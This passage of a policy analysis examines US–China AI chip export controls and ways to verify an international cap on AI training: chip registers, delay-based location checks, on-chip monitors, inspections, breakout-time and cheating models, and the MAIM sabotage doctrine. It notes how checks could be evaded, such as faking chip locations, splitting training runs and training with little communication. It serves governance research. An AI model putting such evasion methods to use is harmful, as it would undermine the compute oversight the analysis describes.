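If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the estimated world rate, losing a third of its computing power for advanced training would set China back a little over five months, and losing a fifth would set it back about three. If Chinese companies replaced half of the lost third with Huawei or smuggled chips, the delay would fall to less than two and a half months. Slower growth would make the delay longer. These estimates cover only computing power, so better algorithms could close the gap between models sooner.

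Six months would be useful for testing a dangerous model or fixing a security problem, but it is a short time to negotiate a treaty. Two months were not enough for the United States and China to settle how their channel for AI incidents would work. The leader can also use the time only once. If American developers stopped for six months while Chinese developers continued, the extra lead would be gone, and the pause could be extended only if Chinese developers held back too.

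A lead over China would not remove the competition between American companies such as OpenAI and Google. Export controls could make a government more willing to impose a pause on all its own developers, but the present administration does not want one. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, an argument for continuing development.

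Export controls may not slow AI development worldwide. When memory and packaging limit chip production, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China will usually go to another buyer, so the world's total computing power stays the same. This could make an agreement easier to verify if the chips went to well-monitored data centres, but it does not delay the first dangerous system.

### Do controls make China build its own chips?

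In 2014, eight years before the American controls, China set up the Big Fund to finance its chip industry. Chinese officials have continued to favour domestic chips even though companies may now buy H200s. Lifting the controls would therefore be unlikely to end China's effort to make its own chips.

The controls seem to have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. The official push towards domestic processors began after Washington blocked the H20. Without the controls, Beijing would have had to persuade companies to give up better foreign chips, which might have been much harder.

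Controls on machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they limit what Chinese factories can produce for those customers. They have not stopped Chinese progress. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although American controls were meant to hold China at about 14 nanometres. But Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, partly because it is short of memory.

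The United States has helped create demand for Chinese AI chips while making them harder to manufacture. If the main aim were to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers until it joined an agreement, it would be better to sell it chips and withhold chipmaking machines. MIRI's draft does roughly this for members, with stricter rules for machines than for chips. The H200 policy was a step in that direction, but it may have come too late to attract many buyers.

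The November rule moves in the opposite direction. It should hurt Chinese developers for some time, because Huawei cannot quickly replace 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The rule also gives those developers another reason to finance Huawei's expansion.

### What has Washington traded its controls for?

Export controls can help bring about an agreement only if the United States can trade them for something. It has done so at least once. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In October China restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. After Trump and Xi negotiated in South Korea, China agreed to suspend its restrictions and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Under the official text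 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it.

The affiliates rule was a general restriction on blacklisted companies, and the United States did not have to release AI chips. An earlier dispute concerned chips more directly, but the American concession was much smaller. In May 2025 the Commerce Department revised a press release that had said using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere violated American law. The new version only warned of the risks. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports that China had complained through the two countries' trade talks. Beijing still objected after the change because it considered the guidance itself discriminatory.

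It is doubtful that Washington licensed H200s in exchange for Chinese concessions. The decision came a few weeks after the truce, but Washington's clearest gain was the prospect of tariff revenue. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has since raised the possibility of letting China buy Blackwell processors too, perhaps in two or three years, when Nvidia has better ones. China has less reason to offer anything for those chips if American companies will be selling them anyway.

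These episodes show that both governments will give up export restrictions when keeping them does enough harm. But they did so in exchange for minerals and calmer trade relations, and neither side offered to limit its AI development. Once Washington has lifted a control in return for rare earths, it cannot offer to lift the same control in return for inspections. It could impose new controls, as it did in November, but China might then doubt that any American concession would last.

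China also has export controls it can bargain with. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that China needed to stop the spiral of new American controls and should avoid reimposing its own controls on rare earths, because doing so would destroy the truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027.

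Congress may limit what a president can offer. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and the research economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump now had less room to keep his promises. The president can relax a Commerce Department rule without Congress, but if lawmakers wrote the controls into law, he would probably need their agreement to relax them as part of a deal.

### When inspection looks like containment

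China would have to trust that inspectors were enforcing a shared limit, not looking for ways to hold back its industry. American export controls make that harder because they use much of the same information that inspectors would need. Inspectors could use a register of chips and customers to show that nobody was training a forbidden model, but Washington could also use it to identify companies to cut off.

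The November rule gives companies a good reason to be wary of disclosure. In the rule's introduction, the bureau says that a 2023 restriction already covered some rented computing, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. It tells companies that broke this restriction to report themselves. National Law Review finds this reading surprising because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. A data centre operator that thought it was obeying the law may now have to declare a violation. Companies that expect this treatment will be reluctant to give inspectors full records, even if the inspectors don't work for the bureau.

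The controls have not stopped all cooperation. Three days after Washington announced the rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military AI. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. But a principle about human control is much easier to accept than inspections of a chip plant. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety, where any discussion of verification would probably have to start.

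Chinese officials might also use containment as an excuse to refuse inspections they disliked for other reasons. Removing the export controls would test that, but it would give up the leverage they provide before China admitted any inspectors. Offering to lift the controls in stages as China admitted inspectors would be safer.

### From a unilateral control to a shared one

A shared control would use many of the same tools against states that refused a limit. The table compares the November rule with the kind of control in MIRI's draft.

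| | November 2026 rule | Control shared by parties to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Companies from listed countries, whatever they plan to train | States that refuse the limit or break it |
| How they can regain it | Apply for a licence, with no published criteria | Join the agreement and accept inspection |
| What the suppliers' own developers must accept | No limit on training | The same limit as everyone else |
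| Who decides | American officials | The parties together |
| Who receives the records | The US government | Inspectors who answer to all parties |

The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands already rewarded countries for adopting matching controls. To turn export controls into shared controls, Washington would also have to reward countries for limiting their own AI development, and accept the same limit at home. The November rule is still far from that. For example, Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel cannot become "authorized" under the rule because Israel is not on the required country lists. Under shared controls, Israel could qualify by agreeing to the terms.

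China would need a route to membership as well. If it accepted the limit and the inspections, the other parties would have to sell it AI chips on the same terms as anyone else, and the restriction on renting would have to end. Many in Congress would object. But a monitored chip that nobody may use for a forbidden run is much less threatening than the chips Washington is trying to withhold today, so it would be natural to offer China access to chips in return for inspections.

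In exchange, China would have to apply the control to its own exports, or Huawei could supply the states that Nvidia had cut off. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would also need a say in the decisions, since their companies' products would be among those withheld. Washington now threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export system. Other governments could defend those penalties more easily if the penalties protected a limit that the United States had also accepted.

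## Can subsidies and chip rules be written so that a limit could be enforced later?

An international limit would be easier to enforce if inspectors could already find the chips and enter the buildings that house them. Governments can arrange some of this now, while companies are asking them for grants, export licences and land. A register of chips or a right of entry needs only a law or a contract. Circuits that count a chip's operations need a new chip design and could take most of a decade to become common. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location or inventory checks on exported AI chips, but the counting circuits had been proposed and not yet built.

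*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms on a four-step scale. Those rated "currently deployable" already work, "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, others still need research and development, and the rest are speculative. The table applies these ratings to six measures that a government could attach to its support. The last column is a judgement about who would probably pay, since no law has settled this.

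| Measure | Readiness | Must it be in the chip before manufacture? | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Near-term | No | Companies for the reports, government for the register |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; hardened versions need research | Not for recent Nvidia chips | Chipmaker for the software, government or industry for the servers |
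| Tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip | Needs research | Usually | Chip designer, then its customers |
| Inspection of fabs and data centres | Deployable now | No | Mostly government |
| Reports of large training runs | Deployable if regulators trust the developer; proof needs research | Not for reports | Developers and data centres |
| Renting instead of selling | Near-term for identity checks; operators can already cut customers off | No | Customers, through the rent |

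### A register of chips and owners

A register could give each chip an identity and record every transfer, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, and also require owners to report when they move or scrap a chip. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a secret key inside the chip is better. Nvidia already fuses keys into its H100s at the factory. Researchers are also studying whether tiny manufacturing differences could be used to identify individual chips.

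Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Knowing a chip's owner is not enough to locate it, because a large company has many buildings. Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to an owner, but has identified the facilities for only about 15 percent of them.

A register also depends on someone checking the names in it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation into the Commerce Department's licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei had designed those chips itself, so tracking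 software on Nvidia's chips would not have detected them. A subsidised fab could instead agree to find out who is behind each order for large processors and keep the records.

### How to check where a chip is

In the most practical method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so

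maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. Answers to several servers narrow the area further. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. To fake a nearer location, he would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

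Estimates of how accurately a chip can be located vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, gives a median of about 60 miles. Either is accurate enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. A limit on training would need more precision. An owner could move chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town without the location check detecting it, so someone would still have to count the chips in the building.

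The checks are cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using a few dozen servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, which puts the need at 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. That is at most $12.5 million a year, or about $2 for each H100-equivalent likely to go to countries other than the United States and China in 2026. Updating the chips' built-in software could also extend the checks to those Nvidia has already exported.

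The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But a small team has demonstrated the method on H100s, so the remaining doubts are about whether it would work on large numbers of chips and against owners who try to cheat.

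Nvidia's latest announcement supports Foster's account. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia. On Blackwell and newer chips, the tool can also confirm that the hardware is genuine.

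TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwells, they would have only about 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the program will start, what the penalty for refusing would be, or how it will check location.

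### What Congress is close to requiring

The Chip Security Act would legally require exporters to carry out checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the last of the necessary lawmakers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but at the time of that report it had not yet passed this one.

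Eastland's sources said the bills attached to the package had changed little, so an earlier version is a fair guide to the contents. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), one such version offered in June, would let the Commerce Department choose among audits at the customer's site, declarations by a trusted company, delay-based location checks and other methods. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, manufacturers and sellers to supply the information.

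But the June text leaves out chips inside the United States, where most AI computing power is. It also exempts companies such as TSMC that only manufacture other companies' designs. It does not direct the department to require off-switches or physical changes to a chip. The department could waive the rules if they hurt American competitiveness too much and foreign chips without such checks became plentiful. Officials might therefore drop the checks just when China became an alternative supplier.

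The deadlines are long. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to issue a final rule. Stricter mechanisms might not become mandatory until about the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that audits need only be "periodic", which would give an owner time to move chips before a visit. She says she has no legal experience, but the criticism is sound, and Commerce could address it by ordering visits at short notice.

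The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a related bill that the Senate passed in May, would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The same arrangement could encourage engineers to report an illegal training run if the fines for breaking a limit were large enough.

| Measure | Law or practice in early December 2026 | Pending American bills | Only in research or treaty drafts |
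|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Monthly reports of some shipments to five countries | Record of exported chips and their users | International register |
| Location verification | Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds, with no start date | Location or inventory checks on exported chips | Versions that could resist a state |
| Monitoring on the chip | None | No duty to change hardware | Operation counters, sealed monitors, off-switches |
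| Inspection | American checks on exported chips | Audits as one option | Joint inspection |
| Reports of training runs | EU duties above 10^25 FLOP, based on developers' own figures | None in the chip bills | Proof of what a developer trained |
| Renting | American licence rule for data centres that supply Chinese companies | Remote-access limits written into statute | Shared warnings among data centres |

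The United States had a reporting rule for large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of the American subsidy terms described earlier requires a recipient to report training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

### Monitoring inside the chip

A cap on training compute would be easier to enforce if each chip counted its own operations and its owner could not change the count. Nvidia's H100 chips already have operation counters, so using those would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic rules with cooperative companies, but too weak against anyone determined to cheat.

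Another design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance of operations that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops part of the chip until the owner gets a new digital licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of those in an H100. A third design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and erases its keys if someone opens the case. This design is easier to protect, but engineers don't yet know how much it would slow the chip.

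Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Work that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, and think companies could design and test one version of the sealed monitor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. If they are right, governments would not have to decide before the chips are made, though technicians would need access to every server.

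New chips would quickly outnumber old ones if the industry kept growing. Suppose the stock of computing power grows 2.5 times a year and every chip has the monitor from a certain date. After n years, the share without it is at most

1 ÷ 2.5^n,

which is 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and under 3 percent after four. The older chips would still exist, however, and under a low training threshold even a few hundred of them could matter. A cap on production would also slow the replacement, so the best time to introduce the feature is before a limit takes effect.

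A fab subsidy would not directly put the monitoring circuits into chips, because Nvidia would have to include them in its design and the grant goes to TSMC. A government could forbid a subsidised fab from making AI chips without the monitor, but Nvidia might then move the order to Taiwan. A condition on chip sales would be harder to avoid.

Scher and Thiergart also like a simpler restriction, on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a slow link to the outside, so they can answer users' questions but cannot easily join a large training run. At two bytes per parameter, a training update for a 500-billion-parameter model is about a trillion bytes, which takes about 17 minutes to send over a link of one gigabyte a second. Sending 200,000 updates would take more than six years, whereas the same link could carry about 250,000 written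 answers every second.

That would suit a government that wanted to keep its subsidised data centres busy under a limit. But developers are learning to train with less communication. If a method exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the six years of waiting would fall to less than five days. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He calls limits built into the chip speculative but thinks external limits on a cluster could come sooner.

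### Inspections, reports and rented chips

Inspections need no new hardware, but Ansari notes that they take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A government paying for a plant would need terms that allow entry at short notice, let inspectors count equipment and require the plant to keep records.

To check a training limit, inspectors would compare the computing a data centre's chips could have done with the computing its owner can account for. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. To rule out a run that large, the owner would have to account convincingly for more than 90 percent of the month's chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, the share would be more than 99 percent.

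Data centres already keep records of customers, power and chip use, which provide a first check. Auditors could then rerun random parts of the declared work and see whether the results match. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to random chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

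Software can also estimate what a data centre is doing from its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which such a program recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the operators were not trying to hide anything. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 data centres were training illegally and the program misclassified 5 percent of each group, it would flag nine or ten of the violators and about 50 of the other data centres.

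A reporting duty in a subsidy contract also needs to cover more than the first training run. A developer could train a model just below the threshold and then improve it, enlarge it, or train it on the answers of a bigger model. The developer could also give the finished model more computing time for each answer.

Renting chips already lets an operator identify its customers and cut them off, and it would also make reporting easier. A university or small company would rent time in a monitored data centre instead of buying a few dozen chips. The operator would add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the authorities when the total reached, say, half the training threshold. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing a run equally among three operators, so the operators would have to share their totals. A government could encourage renting by subsidising rent instead of chip purchases,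 though laboratories that use their chips continuously might still prefer to own them.

Any of these methods can fail, which is why they should be combined. Baker and colleagues' 2025 study describes six layers of verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, its methods include security features on chips, separate devices, inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews, but not off-switches or limits on data links. This system could therefore detect a violation, but governments would have to stop it. Separate devices that measure power and network traffic may be especially useful for older or Chinese chips that lack suitable security features. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether such devices could cover every case.

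### Would anyone buy a monitored chip?

Opponents of chip tracking say it would drive customers away. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the mandate to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. Clipper gave officials a way to decrypt calls, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

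A location check does not need access to a customer's data, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the check would not create a backdoor into the chip. Buyers also have few alternatives now, because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, but they will have more if Chinese production grows. The only lasting answer would be for China to require the same checks, so that no seller could win customers by leaving them out.

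Off-switches deserve more suspicion, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari expects many states to refuse off-switches for that reason. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia denies that the chips contain off-switches.

Companies also worry that monitoring will reveal how they design chips or train models. In principle, a chip could prove which program it ran without revealing the program to the inspector. But Nvidia's existing version of this feature does not work across the many chips needed for a large training run, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. Rerunning work in a data centre that both sides trust would avoid some of these problems, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

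### What joint design would solve

If American and Chinese engineers designed the monitor together and published the design, each side could look for hidden functions. Ansari mentions open designs they could start from. The two sides would still have to check that a fab had followed the design, probably by cutting open random chips. If 1 percent of the chips were altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95 percent of the time. But 80 H100-equivalents could complete a training run at MIRI's ceiling in a year, and if only 80 chips in a million were altered, a sample of 300 would include one only about 2 percent of the time.

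Governments could also share control of the licences, so that a large run would need approval from each of them. Nobody has built such a system, and Ansari rates it as speculative. Its designers would have to decide whether the chips keep running when one government doesn't answer. If the chips stop, any government can disable the others' data centres by staying silent, and if they keep running, its silence can allow a forbidden run.

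A state with its own laboratories can probably break into any chip it holds. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, much like the seals nuclear inspectors use, over hardware that is supposed to prevent it. Other governments would then have some warning. If two teams inspected jointly and saw the same broken seal, they would find it harder to dismiss the evidence as one side's accusation. However, they would not find undeclared data centres, and a government could still expel them.

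### Putting the conditions into subsidies

Conditions are easiest to add to grants, because officials could make later payments depend on inspection rights and production records. Companies with signed awards would have to agree to any change. The government has reopened an award before, in the Intel deal, but it loosened the terms. A new condition on the tax credit would probably come too late for most plants because of the deadline for starting construction.

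For data centres in the United States, the exemption from the chip tariff is a better opportunity. Because it is still provisional, the administration could limit it to owners who register their chips and report large training runs. That would cover the chips that the Chip Security Act leaves out. Abroad, the American AI Exports Program could give priority to packages with location verification. Huizenga's amendment similarly asks Commerce to consider easier export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

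A government that does not want a limit today could still prepare to enforce one later by including a clause in its grants that takes effect only if the country joins an agreement. The company would then have to admit the agreement's inspectors and give them its wafer and shipping records from the day the plant opened. Keeping those records from the start matters most, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them years later. Companies would want to be paid for agreeing to admit inspectors they can't yet identify, and the price would depend on what the inspectors could see. TSMC would probably accept far less money to let inspectors count shipments at the loading dock than to let them tour the production line.

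## Does a home chip industry make a state more likely to sign an agreement, or to break it?

A home chip industry makes an agreement easier to break. A contract can oblige a chipmaker to admit inspectors, but the chipmaker's government could later order it to turn them away. A state that makes its own chips could give that order at less risk, because foreign suppliers would have little left to withhold. The effect on signing is less certain. A home chip industry makes a government less afraid that a rival will cheat, but it also gives the government companies, investors and perhaps a lead to protect.

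### Joining, building and then leaving

Scher and colleagues think it would be especially worrying if a country joined their draft agreement, built an AI chip supply chain while a member, and then withdrew. Members could buy chipmaking machines and train engineers openly. The draft's strict rules on these machines and its possible cap on chip production are meant to prevent this.

Article XV of the draft would let a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year, the state would have to disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips, or send them somewhere the council approved. Scher and colleagues found no comparable requirement in earlier treaties. To withdraw, South Korea would have to give up much of a leading export industry, because many of the same machines make phone processors. A government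 with a large chip industry might refuse to sign for that reason alone.

A state that left the agreement to build forbidden AI would probably keep its machines anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. Under Article XII of their draft, members could respond with cyberattacks, seizures of chips or military strikes, normally after trying sanctions.

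The paper also mentions ways to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could put important data centres in third countries. A home fab would make the switches less effective, because a state that expelled the inspectors could then make new chips without switches.

A member could also cheat without leaving. The council would have to agree unanimously to any challenge inspection of a suspected site. While the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection on its territory, and the other would have to rely on routine monitoring and its own intelligence services.

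### How long would a breakout take?

A state's breakout time depends on the chips and plants it already has. The table shows how long different states would need to perform 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in the two looser proposals mentioned earlier, again assuming 40 percent utilisation.

| What the state has at the start | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres | 29 days |
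| No AI chips, but a fab like the one in the earlier example, with memory, packaging and data centres ready | about 5 months |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents in data centres | 290 days |
| No AI chips, no fabs and no foreign supplier | years, perhaps a decade or more |

The fab in the earlier example makes processors equivalent to 480,000 H100s each month. The first ones would be ready after about three months, TSMC's usual production time. If the state added chips to the training run as they arrived, it would finish the run about two months after the first ones arrived. It would overtake a state that started with 100,000 chips and had no fab, so inspectors who counted only installed chips would misjudge which state was closer to breaking out.

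A state without chips or fabs would have to build an entire supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take a decade or more, but they assume that governments have dismantled everyone's chips and fabs. A single state might do it sooner if it could still find a willing supplier.

Better algorithms would shorten all of these times. At the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, the 290 days would become 97 after one year.

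### When would cheating pay?

Breaking an agreement is a gamble, because other governments may stop the project before it succeeds. In a simple model, a government keeps the agreement if

V > (1 − d)G − dP.

V is the value of the agreement to that government, G is its gain if a breakout succeeds, P is the penalty if others stop it, and d is the chance that they do. The right-hand side is the expected value of breaking the agreement.

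Suppose, for illustration, that V is 10, G is 40 and P is 20. If d is 0.6, breaking the agreement is worth 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 10 the government gets by complying. If d is 0.4, breaking it is worth 24 − 8 = 16, so the government does better by cheating. The two options are equal at d = 0.5.

A home chip industry lowers d because it shortens breakout time. Suppose other governments have the same chance of stopping a forbidden run on each day, and need 60 days on average. Then

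d = 1 − e^(−breakout time in days ÷ 60),

which is 99 percent for the state with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 38 percent for the state with a million. On these assumptions, cheating starts to pay at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected output for 2026 exceeds that, although its software might not cope with one run on so many chips.

A home chip industry would change the other terms too. A country with its own chip supply would suffer less if other members stopped selling it chips, so P would be lower. But a country that exports chips could value the agreement more, because members could buy from it freely.

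| Assumed effect of the home industry | Chance of stopping a breakout that others need for compliance to pay |
|---|---|
| None: V = 10, G = 40, P = 20 | 50% |
| The penalty falls from 20 to 5 | 67% |
| The value of the agreement rises from 10 to 20 | 33% |
| Both | 44% |

Together, the two effects would make the agreement slightly easier to maintain, as long as d did not fall much. A country therefore has less reason to cheat on an agreement that lets it sell its chips than on one that closes its plants.

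Leaders' beliefs about superintelligence may matter more than any of this. Suppose they think a successful breakout has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which they value at −300. The expected gain from a successful breakout then falls from 40 to 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 300 = 6. That is less than the 10 they get from the agreement, so they would comply even if nobody could stop them. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade governments to accept a halt.

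### Does a home industry make signing safer?

Leaders who fear superintelligence still have to worry that their rivals don't fear it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) describes the United States and China as facing a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. If so, they could accept imperfect verification, because neither would want to cheat unless it thought the other was cheating.

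A home chip industry can help with a trust dilemma by limiting the damage from misplaced trust. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a government, and racing is worth −5 whatever its rival does. Holding back while the rival cheats costs it 30. If q is the chance that the rival complies, signing is the better choice when

10q − 30(1 − q) > −5,

or when q is above 62.5 percent. Now suppose the government has fabs that would let it catch up quickly, which halves the loss from a rival's cheating to 15. It could then sign if q were above 40 percent. A government that was only half sure of its rival would refuse to sign without the fabs and agree with them.

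The same fabs would make the rival more nervous, because they would shorten the first government's breakout time. Each side might therefore gain some insurance but trust the other less. Inspecting the fabs could reduce this distrust, but both sides would have to accept inspections before they felt secure.

A strong industry also changes the bargaining. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh is unsure whether strengthening the American position would help. If China expected to lose a race, it would have more reason to want a deal, but the United States would have less. For example, if a deal were worth 100 points in total and each side would get 40 without one, there would be 20 points to share. If American subsidies raised what the United States would get without a deal to 55 and lowered China's share to 25, there would still be 20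 points to share, but the United States could demand better terms. If the subsidies instead raised the American share to 65 and left China's at 40, the two sides would need 105 points between them, so no deal could satisfy both.

American statements fit the pessimistic version. In September 2026 Trump rejected closer cooperation on AI, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News). He also said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. This is weak evidence about chip industries in general, since Trump also dislikes international control of AI on principle, and China, which is behind, has not proposed a cap either.

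Marsh warns that waiting for a stronger position gives China time to build its own chip supply chain and leaves inspectors with more chips to find. He suggests starting with a narrow deal in which each country discloses its AI progress and lets the other check its large data centres.

### Deterrence without an agreement

A state that expects to lose an AI race might attack its rival instead of negotiating. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a strategy based on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start by secretly damaging a training run and go as far as bombing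 data centres. Each state would know this and hold back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors combine this threat of sabotage with chip industrial policy. They want the United States to make advanced AI chips at home so that a conflict over Taiwan cannot cut off its supply. They also want governments to track chips and keep them away from terrorists. States would compete to build and use AI, restrained by fear of sabotage rather than by a negotiated cap. To keep the standoff stable, governments would build data centres far from cities, let rivals see enough to know what was happening inside them, and explain in advance how they might escalate.

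Home fabs make sabotage a weaker deterrent and could make it more dangerous. If a rival destroyed a million H100-equivalents, the fab in the earlier example could replace them in about five months, so the attack would achieve less. The rival would have a reason to attack the fab too. AI Frontiers lists chip plants among the targets that China might strike to stop an American superintelligence project. An attack on a plant in Arizona would be more likely to start a war between the United States and China than sabotaging software would.

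In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to hold, given the ones before it. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
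| China then sabotages American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. If each were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. Even 39 percent is a poor basis for a policy whose failure could mean either nuclear war or an uncontrolled race.

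Delaney also collects critics' objections. AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear launch, so a country could increase its computing power gradually without crossing a clear line. It could also move its chips underground or spread its training runs over many sites. China might fear retaliation too much to attack, or expect to catch up by stealing American models. Those who support Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer some of these points, since deterrence often works without a precise line and cyberattacks would allow gradual escalation. But Delaney concludes that a lasting standoff would depend on verification, because a state that doubted its rival's restraint would be tempted to abandon its own first. The strategy would therefore need many of the same inspections as a treaty.

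### Who would oppose a limit at home?

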